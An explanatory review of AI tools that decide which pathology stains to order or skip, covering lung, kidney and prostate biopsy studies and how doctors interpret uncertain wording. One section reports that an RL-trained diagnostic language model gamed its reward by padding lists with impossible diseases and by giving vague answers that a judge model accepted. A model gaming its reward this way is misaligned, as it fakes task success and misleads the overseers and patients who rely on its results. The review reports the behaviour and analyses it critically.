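- The doctor should choose the biopsy method that yields the most and best tissue at the least risk. Somebody can check the sample under a microscope during the procedure, while there is still time to take more.
- The laboratory should fix the tissue in 10% neutral buffered formalin for no longer than 24 to 48 hours, because fixation affects later tests of DNA, RNA and protein.
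- Each core should go into its own wax block, so that staining one core leaves the others untouched.
- Smears and other loose cells from the same procedure can supply DNA and RNA when the cores are used up.

Each time a block goes back on the cutting machine, the technician must trim its face flat again and loses some tissue, so recommending p40 and TTF-1 together wastes less than recommending them on separate days.

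The panel has to stay small to leave enough tissue for sequencing. As a rough example, if a core yields 20 sections, each 3 micrometres thick, the H&E slide and the p40, TTF-1, PD-L1 and ALK stains use five and leave 15. That would be enough for the RNA sequencing in Kokkali and colleagues' sarcoma study, which needed as much tissue as about 13 such sections. Four more antibodies would leave only 11, which would be too few.

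### When the stains conflict or the tissue runs out

In the Bayes table, 11% of biopsies are positive for both stains or negative for both, and the real share may be higher among poorly differentiated tumours. *TTF-1/p63-Positive Poorly Differentiated NSCLC* discusses tumours that carry markers of both subtypes.

The pathologist should look at the stained slides again before ordering more tests, because some apparent conflicts are not real. Normal cells lining the air sacs stain for TTF-1, and a few of them trapped inside a squamous tumour can make it look positive. If the laboratory used p63, repeating the test with p40 may remove the conflict. Squamous carcinoma normally stains strongly for these markers across most of the tumour, so a few faintly positive cells are weaker evidence of it. A mucus stain can reveal an adenocarcinoma that formed no glands.

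If both markers are truly positive, the tumour may be adenosquamous, which a needle biopsy cannot establish. If both are negative, "anything else" becomes the most likely group in the example, with a probability of 0.36. The next stains should then test whether the tumour is a carcinoma and whether it has spread from another organ, though the patient's history may be more informative than another antibody.

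If only one tissue section is left and several tests are outstanding, the system should favour the test whose result would change treatment, which may be a gene test rather than the stain needed to name the subtype. The pathologist can then report the tumour as not otherwise specified (NOS) and list the tests that the laboratory could not run. A second biopsy exposes the patient to new risk, so it makes sense only if the missing result could change the treatment.

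### A kidney system that orders its own stains

*Uncertainty-aware AI for tumor subtyping with histology and immunohistochemistry* (Hosseini, Hannetel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that classifies kidney tumours from the H&E slide. If its confidence is high, the system accepts that classification. Otherwise it requests immunohistochemistry (IHC), and a second classifier uses the results. Accuracy was 97.5% in cross-validation on the developers' own patients and 95% at outside centres. About a quarter of cases needed IHC. The system also includes a network that adjusts the colours of slides from other laboratories.

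*Uncertainty-aware Renal Cell Carcinoma Subtype Classification* (Hosseini, 2024) describes an earlier version and shows how the trigger works. A tree of small networks assigns each tile to one of four types: clear cell, papillary or chromophobe carcinoma, or oncocytoma, which is benign. The most common type among the tumour tiles is the predicted subtype, and its share of those tiles is the confidence. If 70 of 100 tumour tiles are classified as clear cell carcinoma, the confidence is 0.70, which is below the threshold of 0.82.

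The markers came from a set of seven: CK7, CD10, CAIX, vimentin, E-cadherin, PAX8 and AMACR. Pathologists scored how strongly and widely each one stained. The second classifier selected CK7 as the most useful marker. The classifier's accuracy was 72.3% with one marker, 92.6% with two or three, 95.1% with four and 97.5% with five or six. With two or three markers, it sometimes changed a correct answer from the slide to a wrong one. Bayes' rule would reduce that risk because it weighs a weak stain result against the slide's evidence instead of replacing that evidence.

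The cohorts were small. Training and cross-validation used 124 patients from Nice, including 15 with chromophobe carcinoma and 15 with oncocytoma, the pair that most often needs stains. The test sets had 16 more patients from Nice, 20 from Lyon and 20 from Paris. On the H&E slide alone, accuracy was 80% in Lyon and 70% in Paris, where the networks often mistook papillary carcinoma for chromophobe. The thesis had no stain results from either city, so the full system could not be tested there. If the 95% accuracy in the 2026 study refers to the same 40 patients from Lyon and Paris, it means two errors, and the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

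The trigger also misses some errors. In the training cases used to set the threshold, a quarter of the wrong answers had a confidence above about 0.85, so those cases would not have been sent for laboratory tests. That estimate rests on very few errors, but the weakness is built into the measure, because confidence is high when all the tiles resemble the same wrong tumour. Hosseini also set the threshold on slides that the networks had trained on, where confidence tends to be too high.

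Finally, the system decides whether to stain but not which stains suit the patient. In the 2024 version, every flagged patient received the same panel. If the list had narrowed to chromophobe carcinoma and oncocytoma, CK7 alone would often have been enough. (The next section covers AI that decides when prostate biopsies need IHC.)

### Training a language model to request tests

A more flexible approach is to let a model write its own list of diagnoses and tests. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a small language model of 7 billion parameters to do this. The model receives the clinical history and a description of the slide as text, but never the image. It first lists up to ten diagnoses, starting with the most likely, and names tests to distinguish between them. It then receives results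 and gives a final diagnosis.

Training used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a score strengthens the habits that earn more. If the true diagnosis is in position $i$ on a list of $n$, the main part of the score is

$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}},$$

and it is zero if the true diagnosis is missing. The setting $\tau$ controls how much a long list costs. Hua and colleagues used 0.8 for the first answer and 1.5 for the final one. With $\tau = 0.8$, a list of two with the right diagnosis first earns 0.78, and a list of ten with the right diagnosis first still earns 0.71. With 1.5, the same lists earn 0.66 and 0.49, so the model learns to commit itself once the results are in.

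A larger language model judges whether the requested tests could distinguish between the listed diagnoses, and a good request adds 0.1 to the score. Certain kinds of cheating subtract 0.3, and a badly formatted answer gets only a penalty.

The model cheated in two ways. It learned to append rare diseases to every case, including some that were impossible for the patient's sex. The formula does little to discourage this, since padding a first list from two diagnoses to ten lowers the score by only 0.06. The model also gave vague diagnoses, such as a broad category, which the judge tended to accept as a match for many diseases. To counter the first, Hua and colleagues penalised any diagnosis that contradicted the true one or basic medical facts. For the second, they gave the judge a list of known look-alikes for the case and applied the same penalty to any diagnosis that also fitted most of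 them.

No real laboratory could run the tests the model requested, so the researchers simulated one. The simulator is given the true diagnosis. It reuses the patient's real results where the published case includes them, and otherwise uses a database of more than 24,000 links between 1,629 diseases and 465 antibody markers. If the database has no answer, a language model generates a plausible result. The simulator randomly drops some of its less certain results to imitate failed tests. In Hua and colleagues' evaluation, 84.8% of its output was rated correct, compared with 80.2% for a language model without the real results or the database.

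They trained on 959 Chinese cases and tested on 386 others, 110 of them in English.

| Model | True diagnosis on the first list | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters, no extra training | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters, no extra training | 62.4% | 45.0% |
| QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model | 63.6% | 48.2% |
| Hua and colleagues, 32 billion, trained on worked examples | 63.6% | 48.9% |
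| Hua and colleagues, 7 billion, reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 38.2% |

The training clearly worked for a model of this size. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked examples instead scored only 49.6% and 30.1%. But larger models matched the trained model at listing diagnoses and did better at using the results. The cases were mostly difficult or atypical, and the trained model got about six in ten wrong even with the test results. Much larger models now exist and would probably score higher.

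The score also gives the model less training in choosing tests than the method's purpose suggests. The right diagnosis adds up to 1 to the score, and a sensible request adds 0.1. The score doesn't depend on how many tests the model requests, so asking for 20 stains earns the same bonus as asking for two.

### What a simulated laboratory cannot show

In one of Hua and colleagues' published cases, a patient with a history of liver cancer had a needle biopsy from the floor of the mouth, and the slide showed liver-like cells with bile. The trained model requested 14 antibodies, two special stains and tests of five genes. A real core might not have held enough tissue for half of these, and a pathologist would probably have started with one or two liver markers. The simulator supplied the results because it doesn't account for limited tissue, waiting time or cost.

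The same request included "ACCP", normally the abbreviation for a blood test used in rheumatoid arthritis. The simulator returned a positive result, and the model cited it as evidence of liver cancer. A real laboratory would have queried the request. A model trained on invented results can learn to treat meaningless tests as informative.

The simulator generates test results from the true diagnosis, so it tends to return the typical pattern for that disease. Only 287 of the 959 training cases had real test results. The patients who most need a good choice of test are often those whose tumours stain atypically, such as the NUT carcinoma that was positive for TTF-1. High scores in the simulator therefore show that a model knows the textbook patterns, but give little evidence of how it would handle conflicting results in a real patient.

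The penalties did not eliminate the model's recurring errors either. For a 96-year-old woman with Kaposi sarcoma of the eyelid, eight of the model's first ten suggestions were metastatic tumours, including "metastatic lipoma", although lipomas are benign. None of the ten was Kaposi sarcoma.

*MTBBench* (2025) lets models request files from real patients, so no results have to be invented. One part covers 26 people with head and neck cancer, each with about 40 files, mostly IHC images. The best of the models tested answered 69% of the questions correctly, and the models often failed to reconcile conflicting evidence in the files. Neither this design nor Hosseini's replay of existing stains can show whether a stain that nobody ordered would have been a better choice. An archive in which a laboratory ran a wide panel on every tumour would come closest to a fair test, because any request could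 then be answered with a real result.

### What to put in the recommendation

"Further immunohistochemistry advised" gives a pathologist nothing to act on. Hua and colleagues' judge was right to reject requests such as "molecular testing" that did not say which test. A usable recommendation names the test, the diagnoses it separates, the meaning of each possible result and the tissue required. For the example biopsy, it could read:

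> This is a poorly differentiated non-small-cell carcinoma, and adenocarcinoma and squamous carcinoma both remain possible. I recommend staining two new sections for p40 and TTF-1, and cutting the reserve sections for gene tests in the same session. If TTF-1 is positive and p40 is negative, the tumour is an adenocarcinoma. If p40 is positive and TTF-1 is negative, it is a squamous carcinoma, but I recommend adding a NUT stain if the patient is young or has never smoked. If both stains are positive or both are negative, I recommend asking a lung pathologist to review the slides before cutting more tissue.

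A test is unnecessary if the system would recommend the same next step after every possible result, which writing out the results in advance will show. The tissue line has to reflect how much tissue is left in the block. The system cannot judge this from a scanned slide, so a technician should confirm that enough remains before cutting. If the laboratory does not offer the test, for example because it has no NUT antibody, the recommendation should include where to send a section.

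## Using AI to skip a test: the evidence from prostate biopsies

A confident model can also give a pathologist a reason to cancel a test. This use of AI has the most clinical evidence in prostate biopsies, where the pathologist first has to decide whether a small group of glands is benign or cancerous. One kind of stain is usually enough to tell.

### What the stain shows

A benign prostate gland has a thin outer layer of basal cells, which cancerous glands lack. Basal cells can be hard to see on an H&E slide, so the laboratory stains for proteins they make, usually p63 or high-molecular-weight cytokeratin. Glands with a coloured rim are probably benign, and a group of glands without one is probably cancer.

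There are exceptions. Adenosis, a harmless overgrowth of small glands, may show basal cells in as few as 10% of its glands, and a few cancers stain as if they had basal cells. Pathologists therefore interpret the stain together with the H&E slide. If doubt remains, often because the suspicious area contains only a few glands, they may report "atypical small acinar proliferation" (ASAP), which means cancer is possible but unproven.

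Some laboratories stain every prostate biopsy in advance, while others wait for a request. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*, Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues (2025) studied laboratories where pathologists requested stains for 56% of patients in Norway, 58% in France and 38% in Switzerland. Of the stained slides in the study, 55%, 59% and 40% respectively were benign. In many of these cases the pathologist probably expected a benign result and wanted to be sure.

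### A model that orders stains in advance

*Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies* (Chatrian, Colling and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system that ordered stains instead of cancelling them. The aim was to shorten the wait at a British teaching hospital, where biopsies that needed stains took an average of 7 days and 10 hours to report, against 4 days and 5 hours for the rest. Pathologists spent 33 minutes on a case with stains and 18 minutes on one without, partly because the cases with stains were harder and partly because they had to be studied twice. If a model ordered the stains as soon as the H&E slide was ready, the pathologist would need only one sitting, which Chatrian and colleagues estimated would save 11 minutes per case.

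Three pathologists outlined 641 areas that had led them to order a stain. A neural network learned to distinguish these areas from clearly benign or clearly cancerous tissue, and a second classifier used its results to decide whether each slide needed a stain. In cross-validation, these decisions matched the pathologists' orders 99% of the time. Each of the three pathologists then marked which of 222 new slides they would want a stain for. The model agreed with one of them on 98% of slides, but with the other two on only 76% and 67%. The pathologists agreed with one another on 61% to 64% of slides.

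These results reflect the model's training labels, which recorded whether a pathologist had ordered a stain. That decision depends on the pathologist as well as the tissue. Chatrian and colleagues list fatigue, experience and personality among the things that influence it, and warn that a tool trained at one centre may not fit the practice of another. A model trained on the decisions of cautious pathologists, who order more stains, will order more too. Blilie and colleagues object that this approach speeds up the work without reducing the number of needless stains.

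The pathologists' first impressions of the outlined areas were also usually right. Of the 231 areas that they thought looked like cancer and only wanted to confirm, 210 (91%) were cancer. They judged another 144 atypical but probably benign, but six of these (4%) were cancer, and a system that cancels stains has to recognise those six.

Mistakes by the ordering tool do less harm. If it fails to request a stain, the pathologist can still order it after looking at the slide, and the patient loses a few days. If a system wrongly advises against a stain and the pathologist agrees, a cancer may go undiagnosed.

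### Cancelling stains below a 1% threshold

Blilie and colleagues used a model that estimates the probability of cancer on an H&E slide. Its developers trained it on pathologists' diagnoses and grades, not on their orders for stains. The training data included nothing from the French and Swiss laboratories or from the Norwegian patients whose slides were used for testing.

The test included only slides for which a pathologist had needed a basal-cell stain. There were 510 of these, and 250 showed cancer. The researchers asked what would have happened if the laboratory had stained only the slides that scored above a threshold.

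| Laboratory | Slides (cancers) | Threshold 0.50: stains avoided, cancers missed | Threshold 0.20: stains avoided, cancers missed | Threshold 0.01: stains avoided, cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 234 (105) | 129, 9 | 120, 5 | 104, 0 |
| France | 112 (46) | 66, 3 | 60, 0 | 47, 0 |
| Switzerland | 164 (99) | 64, 10 | 61, 7 | 34, 0 |

At the 1% threshold, the laboratories would have avoided 44.4%, 42.0% and 20.7% of the stains without missing a cancer. The Swiss figure is lower partly because more of the Swiss slides showed cancer. But the model also cleared only 52% of the benign Swiss slides, against 81% in Norway and 71% in France. Blilie and colleagues suggest that the laboratories differ in how readily they order stains, and their figures fit this. The Swiss pathologists stained 7% of all their slides, while the others stained 20% and 22%. A laboratory that reserves stains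 for its hardest slides has few stains on easy slides left to cancel. As a share of all prostate slides, the saving would be about 9% in Norway and France and 1.4% in Switzerland.

Blilie and colleagues compared thresholds from 0.5 down to 0.01 on the test slides themselves, and they do not say that they had settled on 1% beforehand. The perfect score came from the lowest threshold they tried, and it would be less convincing if they had picked that threshold after seeing that it missed nothing. In the protocol for the wider project, *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025) undertook to choose any thresholds on development and tuning data, and they listed slides that needed IHC as a planned subgroup. Because 1% is a round number, they probably did not tune it closely to the test slides,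 but it still needs testing on new ones.

The table also suggests that the model underestimates the risk of cancer on slides that puzzle pathologists, so a score of 1% should not be read as a 1% risk. Of the 56 slides that scored between 0.01 and 0.20, 12 (21%) were cancers. If the scores were calibrated for these difficult slides, the share would be below 20%, and probably well below it. A hospital should treat the threshold as a setting that worked on these slides, and not promise its doctors that fewer than 1 in 100 cleared slides will contain cancer.

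### How many misses a zero can hide

Finding no misses among 250 cancers doesn't prove that the model never misses one. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in 250 independent cancers is $(1-p)^{250}$. The largest miss rate that would still give a clean result at least one time in 20 satisfies

$$(1-p)^{250} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/250} \approx 0.012.$$

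The result is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.2%. Among 1,000 slides like these, the system would cancel about 363 stains and could miss up to six of the 490 cancers. Even with six misses, cancelling would be justified under the cost rule unless a missed cancer did more than about 60 times as much harm as a stain.

The limit is somewhat optimistic. Some slides came from the same patient, so they are not 250 independent tests, and the calculation assumes that the researchers had fixed the threshold in advance. Each laboratory's result alone is consistent with a higher miss rate, up to 3.0% for the 99 Swiss cancers and 6.3% for the 46 French ones. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026) reports a system that detected all 109 cancers in its test, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to 2.7%. The consensus of 11 pathologists missed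 two of those cancers, so a system with a small miss rate isn't necessarily worse than its users. Researchers would need about 3,000 cancers without a miss to show a rate below 0.1%.

The kind of cancer missed also matters. In the study by Blilie and colleagues, a pathologist re-examined the 22 slides that the model missed at the 0.50 threshold, then discussed them with a second pathologist. In 18, the suspicious area looked low-grade and contained at most a minimal amount of the least aggressive cancer. Another probably showed ductal adenocarcinoma, a rare subtype that the developers had not specifically trained the model to detect. The other three showed aggressive cancers in crushed or folded tissue, which the reviewers thought a pathologist would be very unlikely to overlook.

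That review also raised doubts about the reference diagnoses. The reviewers could look at the original stains for six low-grade Norwegian slides, all recorded as cancer in the original reports. They confirmed cancer on two, considered three suspicious and called one benign. The stain is good evidence, but experts can still disagree about the smallest areas.

These figures are also calculated as if pathologists always followed the model, which Blilie and colleagues don't recommend. They propose that a pathologist who thought cancer unlikely could skip the stain if the model also found no cancer, and that one who strongly suspected cancer would order the stain whatever the model's result. This would probably catch some of the model's errors and save fewer stains, but a study of old slides can't measure the size of either effect.

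### What happened in the Dutch trial

Eloy and colleagues (2023) found that pathologists requested fewer stains with AI assistance, but Blilie and colleagues point out a weakness in the experiment. The pathologists knew that every slide had needed a stain in clinical practice, and they could look at the stains in the first round before assessing the same slides with AI in the second. Prospective studies avoid this problem because pathologists are diagnosing new patients.

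*Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) reports on CONFIDENT P, a trial of 82 patients and 237 slides in Utrecht. The trial assigned patients to two groups in alternating two-week periods. In the control group, pathologists had a stain along with every H&E slide. In the other group, they used Paige Prostate Detect, a commercial system that marks suspicious slides, and requested stains only when needed, though they had to request one for every slide on which they saw no cancer.

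The AI group used 45% fewer stains per patient with detected cancer (relative risk 0.55, 95% interval 0.39 to 0.72) and 59% fewer per slide with cancer. This saved €1,700, or 34 stains at €50 each. Pathologists were confident or highly confident in 80% of their diagnoses with AI and 56% without it. AI did not reduce the time they spent per slide.

Pathologists in the trial skipped stains on slides where they could already see cancer, but they still had to stain negative slides, which protects against a missed cancer. The trial therefore did not test the kind of cancellation that Blilie and colleagues propose. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step* (2022), an earlier article from the same hospital, explains that staining all negative cases gives a trial of tumour detection a reference standard, which tasks such as grading lack. Staining these cases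 also makes the trial safe for patients, but it leaves open what would happen if pathologists stopped staining slides that look benign.

The two groups also differed in more than the use of AI, because the control group stained every biopsy while the AI group could choose. Pathologists who could choose but had no AI would presumably also have ordered fewer stains, but the trial had no such group. The result therefore applies most directly to laboratories that stain every biopsy. The trial registry ISRCTN lists the study as single-centre and non-randomised.

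### Articulate Pro

Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, describe a much larger study, Articulate Pro, with 1,613 cases at three English hospitals. Pathologists first worked without AI. In a later phase at two of the hospitals, they recorded a diagnosis, checked the Paige system's output and resolved any disagreement. In the last phase, they could consult the system at any point. The study compares stain use in the first and last phases.

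| Hospital | Cases stained without AI | Cases stained with AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 118 of 303 (39%) | 81 of 336 (24%) | 0.50 (0.35 to 0.71) |
| B | 35 of 136 (26%) | 22 of 157 (14%) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| C | 50 of 125 (40%) | 23 of 111 (21%) | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.62) |

An odds ratio of 0.50 means that the odds of a case being stained halved, not that there were half as many stains. The odds are the number of stained cases divided by the number of unstained ones, and at hospital A they fell from 118/185 to 81/255, or from 0.64 to 0.32. The share of cases with a stain fell by 38% there, by 46% at hospital B and by 48% at hospital C. The odds ratios in the table are also adjusted for the mix of diagnoses, because ASAP cases need stains far more often than others.

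Stain use fell at all three hospitals, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Causes other than the AI are harder to rule out, because the study compared different periods and did not randomise patients. Pathologists may have come to order fewer stains over time, or ordered fewer because they knew that researchers were counting. At hospital C, which had the largest fall, only two pathologists took part in both periods. Another worked only in the first period and two only in the last, so part of the fall there could be due to the change in pathologists.

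The study also cannot show that the skipped stains were unnecessary, because its reference standard was the final diagnosis, which the pathologist made with the AI's help. If both missed a cancer, the study would have counted the benign result as correct, and Browning and colleagues did not follow patients to check for missed cancers. They found no significant change in the mix of diagnoses between the two periods. Across the three hospitals, the share of cases with cancer was 72% before and 75% after. This makes a large number of missed cancers unlikely, but a handful among 604 cases would not show up in these figures.

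The system's errors were mostly in cases where a stain matters most. In the two main phases with AI, it marked nothing suspicious in 15 of the 55 cases that ended with a diagnosis of ASAP, and in two cases of cancer. The pathologists recognised these cases anyway, so they were evidently not treating a clear result from the AI as final. If they had been, they might have skipped the stain in some of the most doubtful cases.

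In another case, a pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain, but recorded the case as benign because the AI's result was still to come. The AI marked the area, which led to a stain that showed a low-grade cancer. Browning and colleagues acknowledge that the pathologist would have ordered the stain without the AI. The case therefore shows how the prospect of a second opinion can change a doctor's first decision, but it is weak evidence that the system finds cancers that people miss.

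Eight pathologists completed the final survey. They ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the system's most useful function, which suggests that some of the cancelled stains were for slides that looked benign. But only one agreed that AI might reduce requests for stains. Paige, which makes the system, helped design the study and write the paper but took no part in the analysis.

### A needless test or a safety check

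These results may mean that pathologists order many stains whose results they could have predicted, and that AI gives them enough assurance to skip them. Each stain costs money, uses up tissue and delays the diagnosis, and a patient with benign glands gains nothing from waiting several days for a stain to confirm it. At hospital A in the English study, the average time to a report fell by 30 hours, but the other two hospitals had no significant reduction.

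A stain adds evidence that the H&E slide does not contain, while the AI analyses the same image again. Crushed tissue or an unusual cancer can mislead both the pathologist and the model, and without the stain no other test would catch the error. Six of Chatrian and colleagues' 144 "probably benign" areas were cancers, so low suspicion is sometimes wrong. Skipping stains also removes the information that would reveal a rising miss rate, and doctors may come to rely on the AI too much.

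The case for cancelling stains is strongest when the pathologist's suspicion is already low, the model's score is far below the threshold and the laboratory has tested the threshold on its own slides. Blilie and colleagues suggest that pathologists could at first keep ordering stains as usual and compare the results with the model's predictions. This is the safest way to begin, but it is slow. To show a miss rate below 1%, a laboratory needs 299 stained cancers without a miss. The Swiss laboratory contributed 99 from one year, so it would need about three years.

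### Why subtyping is a harder case

Prostate pathology suits this approach unusually well. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* (Liegertová, Hujová and colleagues, 2026), a review of 2,892 publications, places it among the uses of AI closest to supervised introduction in clinics. The review found that AI tools reach the clinic faster where the input is standardised, the reference standard is defensible and the tool has a limited role.

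In prostate biopsies, the model only has to recognise ordinary benign glands, which are plentiful in any training set, and send everything else for staining. A system that cancelled tests for a tumour subtype would have to exclude each look-alike separately. To put a 1.2% upper limit on the miss rate for each of ten look-alikes, the system would have to be tested on 250 confirmed cases of each, 2,500 in all, without a miss. No hospital has close to 250 cases of any of the rarest types.

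A pathologist can often diagnose prostate cancer from the H&E slide alone and uses the stain to resolve doubt, so skipping the stain is sometimes already normal practice. But the mutation is part of the definition of an *IDH*-mutant astrocytoma, so a laboratory cannot make that diagnosis without testing for it, however low the model's score for the alternatives.

Lung carcinoma is closer to the prostate case, because the choice is often between two subtypes that two reliable stains can separate. A laboratory could copy Blilie and colleagues' design by collecting biopsies for which pathologists had ordered p40 and TTF-1, then counting how many squamous tumours a model would have classified as adenocarcinoma without asking for the stains. The example biopsy would still need the stains, since the model gives squamous carcinoma a probability of 0.33, far above a 1% threshold. For a biopsy with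 clearer glands, the laboratory would still need evidence about the tumours grouped under "anything else", and it is unlikely ever to collect 250 NUT carcinomas.

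## Wording the uncertainty so that doctors act on it

Whether a system recommends a stain or advises against one, a doctor has to read its answer and decide what to do next. When pathologists are unsure of a diagnosis, they use stock phrases such as "consistent with", "suggestive of" or "cannot exclude", and the treating doctor has to guess how sure they were. Research on these phrases gives a fair idea of how doctors would interpret a model's hedges.

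### How doctors read pathologists' hedges

Lindley, Gillies and Hassell (2014), in *Communicating diagnostic uncertainty in surgical pathology reports*, found an expression of uncertainty in 35% of 1,500 reports. They also asked 76 doctors at tumour boards, the meetings where specialists plan treatment, to put a percentage on such phrases, and the answers varied widely.

Jaber, Ammar and Sughayer (2024), in *Communicating uncertainty in pathology reports*, asked 7 pathologists and 29 other doctors, mostly surgeons and oncologists, at a cancer centre in Jordan to read nine invented diagnoses, each with a different phrase. The doctors scored their certainty from 1 to 10 and also said whether they would recommend starting treatment. The table shows six of the phrases.

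| Phrase | Condition in the example | Pathologists' average | Treating doctors' average | Would they treat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with | Graft-versus-host disease | 8.8 | 9.4 | Nearly all would |
| Compatible with | Small-cell lung carcinoma | 7.8 | 9.1 | Nearly all would |
| Suspicious for | Osteosarcoma | 5.2 | 5.6 | No pathologists; almost half of treating doctors |
| Cannot exclude | *Aspergillus*, a fungal infection | 5.2 | 5.5 | Most would |
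| Cannot rule out | Pancreatic adenocarcinoma | 5.2 | 4.5 | Most would not |
| Indefinite for | Invasion by a colon tumour | 4.7 | 4.0 | Mixed |

Pathologists and treating doctors gave "suspicious for" similar scores, but almost half of the treating doctors would have started treatment on that phrase, while no pathologist thought it strong enough. With only seven pathologists, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). The treating doctors' scores also varied more. For "indefinite for", they ranged from 1 to 8, compared with 4 to 5 for the pathologists.

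"Cannot exclude" and "cannot rule out" mean the same thing, yet most doctors would have treated after one and not after the other. This is probably because one example concerned a fungal infection and the other pancreatic cancer. Doctors weigh the harm of a treatment against the risk of waiting, much as in the cost rule. That is sensible, but it means the results reflect the disease as well as the phrase. Only "compatible with" showed a significant difference in scores (p = 0.009), and that would narrowly fail a standard correction for testing nine phrases.

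Larger surveys have had mixed results on whether pathologists and treating doctors read the phrases differently. In *Modifying phrases in surgical pathology reports*, Amin, DeLellis and Fava (2021) compared 17 pathologists with 190 other clinicians at hospitals affiliated with Brown University and found significant disagreement across 18 phrases. In *Use of modifying phrases in surgical pathology reports*, Prieto, Vollmer and Shea (2022) surveyed 160 doctors at one institution about six phrases and found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.72).

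Part of the conflict may arise because the surveys compare group averages. Suppose half the pathologists and half the treating doctors take a phrase to mean 30% certainty, and the rest take it to mean 70%. The averages match, so a survey finds no difference between the groups, but a pathologist and a treating doctor picked at random would disagree half the time. Prieto and colleagues found wide ranges for every phrase despite the matching averages. These ranges matter because a patient depends on one pathologist and one oncologist.

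Studies disagree about how consistently people interpret "compatible with". In the Jordanian study, both groups scored it within a fairly narrow range. But *Communicating certainty in pathology reports* (Gibson, McKinnon and Bentley, 2022), a multicentre study, found the weakest agreement for "compatible with" and "suspicious for", and the strongest for "diagnostic of" and "consistent with".

These surveys measure what doctors think a phrase means. A veterinary study, *Likelihood of Neoplasia for Diagnoses Modified by Probability Terms*, compared such phrases with the true diagnosis in lymph node samples from dogs and cats. Diagnoses marked "possible" were right in 13 of 15 cases, and those marked "probable" in 33 of 43. The difference is well within chance, but there is no sign that the pathologists reserved "probable" for diagnoses more likely to be right. Only diagnoses marked "cannot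 rule out" were right much less often, in 2 of 7 cases.

### Fixed meanings for a few phrases

Prieto and colleagues propose keeping three phrases and tying each to a range of certainty: "suggestive of" for above 25% and up to 50%, "suspicious for" for above 50% and up to 75%, and "consistent with" for above 75%. They would reserve "diagnostic of" for 95% or more. Amin and colleagues also recommend a standard scheme, modelled on those radiologists use for scans.

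A model could follow such a scheme exactly, because it starts from a probability. For the example biopsy, the scheme gives "suspicious for adenocarcinoma" (0.62) and "suggestive of squamous carcinoma" (0.33). But almost half of the treating doctors in Jordan would have started treatment on the phrase "suspicious for". The patient would then receive a drug chosen for adenocarcinoma, despite a one-in-three chance of having squamous carcinoma.

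"Consistent with" raises a similar problem at higher confidence. In this scheme it covers the range from just above 75% up to 95%. If a wrong name is 20 times as harmful as a test, the rule that weighs those harms would require a test throughout that range. Nearly all the doctors in Jordan were ready to treat on the basis of this phrase. Fixed ranges would make the wording consistent, but the doctor would still need to know whether the evidence is good enough to act on.

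A hedge such as "suggestive of adenocarcinoma" also leaves out the reason for the doubt. *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?* lists reasons why a pathologist may not reach a firm diagnosis, including too little tissue, missing clinical information, a mismatch between appearance and stains, inexperience and fear of legal liability. Too little tissue may call for another biopsy, missing information for a phone call, and inexperience for a specialist's opinion.

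### How much weight pathologists give an AI's answer

If a model avoids stock phrases and shows only its answer and a number, doctors may rely on it too much. They may accept a wrong answer without checking it (automation bias), or their own estimate may move towards the first figure they see (anchoring).

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested both with 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches from H&E slides, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. In each round, they assessed half of the patches under time pressure.

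The experts were more accurate overall with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often a wrong AI estimate overturned an assessment that the expert had got right alone. The rate was about 7%, within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made them worse, with the experts relying more on the AI and giving final estimates further from the truth.

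The AI's pull on an estimate can be expressed as the weight of advice,

$$\omega = \frac{F - I}{A - I},$$

where $I$ is the expert's initial estimate, $A$ the AI's estimate and $F$ the final one. An expert who first says 30%, sees the AI's 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate counted nearly as much as the expert's own. Its influence grew under time pressure, though the expert's own view still counted slightly more.

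They interpret this as anchoring bias, but this is debatable. When two independent estimates are equally good, the rational response is to average them, giving each a weight of 0.5. In other research, people move only about 30% of the way towards advice, which is too little. A pathologist who gives a good model equal weight may be behaving sensibly. The error is giving a wrong estimate the same weight as a right one, and the 7% figure is the better evidence of that.

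Every expert worked alone first and then with the AI, so some of the improvement could come from having seen the patches before. The result may also not apply to subtypes, because a pathologist can adjust a tumour-cell percentage by degrees but has to accept or reject a subtype outright.

In *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, 116 pathologists and pathology students graded 12 prostate biopsies. They were right 92% of the time with AI recommendations and 87% without. Like the results in Rosbach and colleagues' study, these show a net benefit from advice that is usually right. Such averages can hide harm in the cases where the advice is wrong, such as when the AI confidently misreads a look-alike tumour.

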